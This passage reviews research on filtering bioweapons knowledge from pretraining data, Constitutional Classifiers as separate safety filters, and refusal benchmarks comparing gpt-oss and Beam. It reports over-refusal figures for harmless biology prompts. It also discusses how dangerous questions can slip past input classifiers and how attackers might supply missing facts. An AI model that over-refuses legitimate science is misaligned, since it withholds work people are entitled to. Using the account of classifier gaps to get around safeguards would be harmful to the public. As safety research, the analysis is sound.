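Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later gave a less favourable account of filtering in a post on X. Wei wrote that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do in those areas. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei thought that making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools.

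Wei gave no figures and did not describe the filters or tests, so outsiders cannot tell how strong this evidence is. It is also hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's results, where filtering greatly reduced dangerous knowledge but barely changed scores on general exams. This may be partly because EleutherAI removed a broad set of documents, while Wei's first finding concerns a narrow set. Exams such as MMLU may also miss damage that a working biologist would notice. Larger models may infer more of the missing information, as J. Wu predicted in 2021 for racist text.

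Wei's reasons for not relying on filtering were its limited effect and its harm to science. Wei does not mention models losing the ability to recognize or refuse harm, so the post should not count as evidence that filtering weapons knowledge makes models worse at refusing.

The company preferred Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check for dangerous content using a written description (the "constitution") of what counts as harmful. Wei considered them a strong defence that developers can adapt to other threats and update quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak. Updating a pretraining filter requires pretraining the model again.

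### How a separate classifier supplies recognition

Filtering the main model's data does not have to leave the whole system unable to recognize danger. A developer can train a second model on the dangerous text and give it only the job of detecting similar text. Consider a filtered assistant that never learned what smallpox is:

1. A user pastes in a paper about growing the virus and asks for help with one of the steps.
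2. The classifier, which trained on labelled examples of dangerous and harmless biology, reads the request and the paper together.
3. If its score is above a threshold, the system blocks the request before the assistant answers.
4. If the request gets through, the classifier can also check the assistant's answer.

Gaps in the assistant's knowledge do not affect the separate classifier's output. A developer who filters pretraining data with a classifier already has a model similar to this one. Chen and colleagues chose as their filter a fine-tuned Constitutional Classifier much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller assistants.

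A classifier can do well in tests and still fail on real text. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents that language models had written. The version that scored highest used a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when they added it to the filter as a second check on real pretraining documents, accuracy on the dangerous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A classifier that checks conversations could fail in the same way when users phrase things unexpectedly.

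In most of the setups covered by *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents, the provider's separate safety filter refused more often than the model itself did. Because the filter acts first, the benchmark can't show how the model would have handled the blocked requests. Such a filter could also keep users from noticing that a model trained on filtered data is poor at recognizing danger.

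A classifier that can catch a user who pastes in a dangerous paper can presumably also catch one who asks a dangerous question directly, so how much a pretraining filter adds against such questions depends on how often the classifier misses them. EleutherAI argues that input classifiers can greatly reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to stop them all. When a dangerous question gets past the classifier, an unfiltered model may answer it correctly, while a filtered one can provide little help unless the attacker also supplies the facts. Filtering also still works if someone steals the weights, and it is one of the few protections that remain when a developer releases them.

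### Refusal in gpt-oss and Beam

Some released models, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, have had both data filtering and refusal training. EleutherAI notes that OpenAI has not reported how much text it removed or how much difference the filtering made.

Reflection AI removed sexual content and personal data from Beam's pretraining corpus. To limit Beam's ability to carry out cyberattacks, it also excluded data such as malware source code and collections of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). It does not mention a filter for biological or chemical weapons, and it describes filters for particular harms as future work. Beam's refusals of dangerous biology requests therefore provide little evidence about the effects of weapons-knowledge filtering. For cyberattacks, the company combined the exclusions with refusal training, so the effects of the two are hard to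 separate.

Reflection AI tested both models on a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses the biology prompts it should and answers the rest. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which has 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 249 that could contribute to a catastrophe and 149 about legitimate research that is easy to misuse. It should answer the other 144, which include harmless questions about alarming subjects. The prompts vary in tone and directness so that a model can't do well just by refusing whenever it sees a word like "dangerous".

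Beam refused 64.6% of the prompts it should refuse, and gpt-oss-120B refused 61.3%. Another open model, Muse Glimmer, refused 77.1%, and none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts, so its Youden's J, the measure used in *RefusalBench*, is about 0.62. The J for gpt-oss-120B is between 0.59 and 0.61.

OpenAI reports filtering for safety, and Reflection AI does not report a biology filter. The two models' refusal rates differ by 3.3 points, which is only about one standard error with 398 prompts. Even a large difference would be hard to attribute to filtering, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and post-training.

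Reflection AI's experiments show how much post-training and model size affect refusal. In a version of Beam trained specifically for safety, reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The next stage, which merged this version with one trained for other skills, lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. In earlier work, enlarging the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by nearly half with the same training data and recipe. Such changes can easily hide an effect like the five-point difference that Maini and colleagues attributed to filtering.

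Beam refused more often than most models, even though it scored the highest of the 13 models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. It scored 61%, and four others were within a point of it. More than half of the expert biologists who took parts of this test scored below 31%. Developers can evidently train a model with this much knowledge to refuse many dangerous requests. It is unknown whether a filtered version of Beam would have refused more or fewer of them.

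### Testing refusal with a matched pair

The two closest comparisons each cover only part of the question. Rathi and Radford used a matched pair, but their subject was medicine. Lee and colleagues studied dangerous biology without filtering pretraining data.

EleutherAI has released its filtered and unfiltered models, so another team could give both the same refusal training without paying for pretraining. BioTIER would be a reasonable first test, but the version Reflection AI ran counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong. Graders should record separately whether a model tried to help and whether its help was useful.

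The test would also need more prompts. With 398 prompts per model and refusal rates near 60%, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one of 5 points. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would raise these chances if the models tended to refuse the same requests.

Trials with human participants would avoid the grading problem by measuring how far people get with a model's help, whether the model refuses or just gives bad advice. But it is hard to run them with enough participants. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used another open model, Kimi K3. Average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi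 K3 group's total.

A matched pair of models could also answer the question the open-book test left unresolved. Once they have had refusal training, researchers could paste threat-related abstracts into some prompts and harmless virology abstracts into others, and ask both models for the same kind of help. If the filtered model helped with the threat-related abstracts more often than the unfiltered one, or refused the harmless ones more often, that would be direct evidence that filtering had weakened its recognition of danger.
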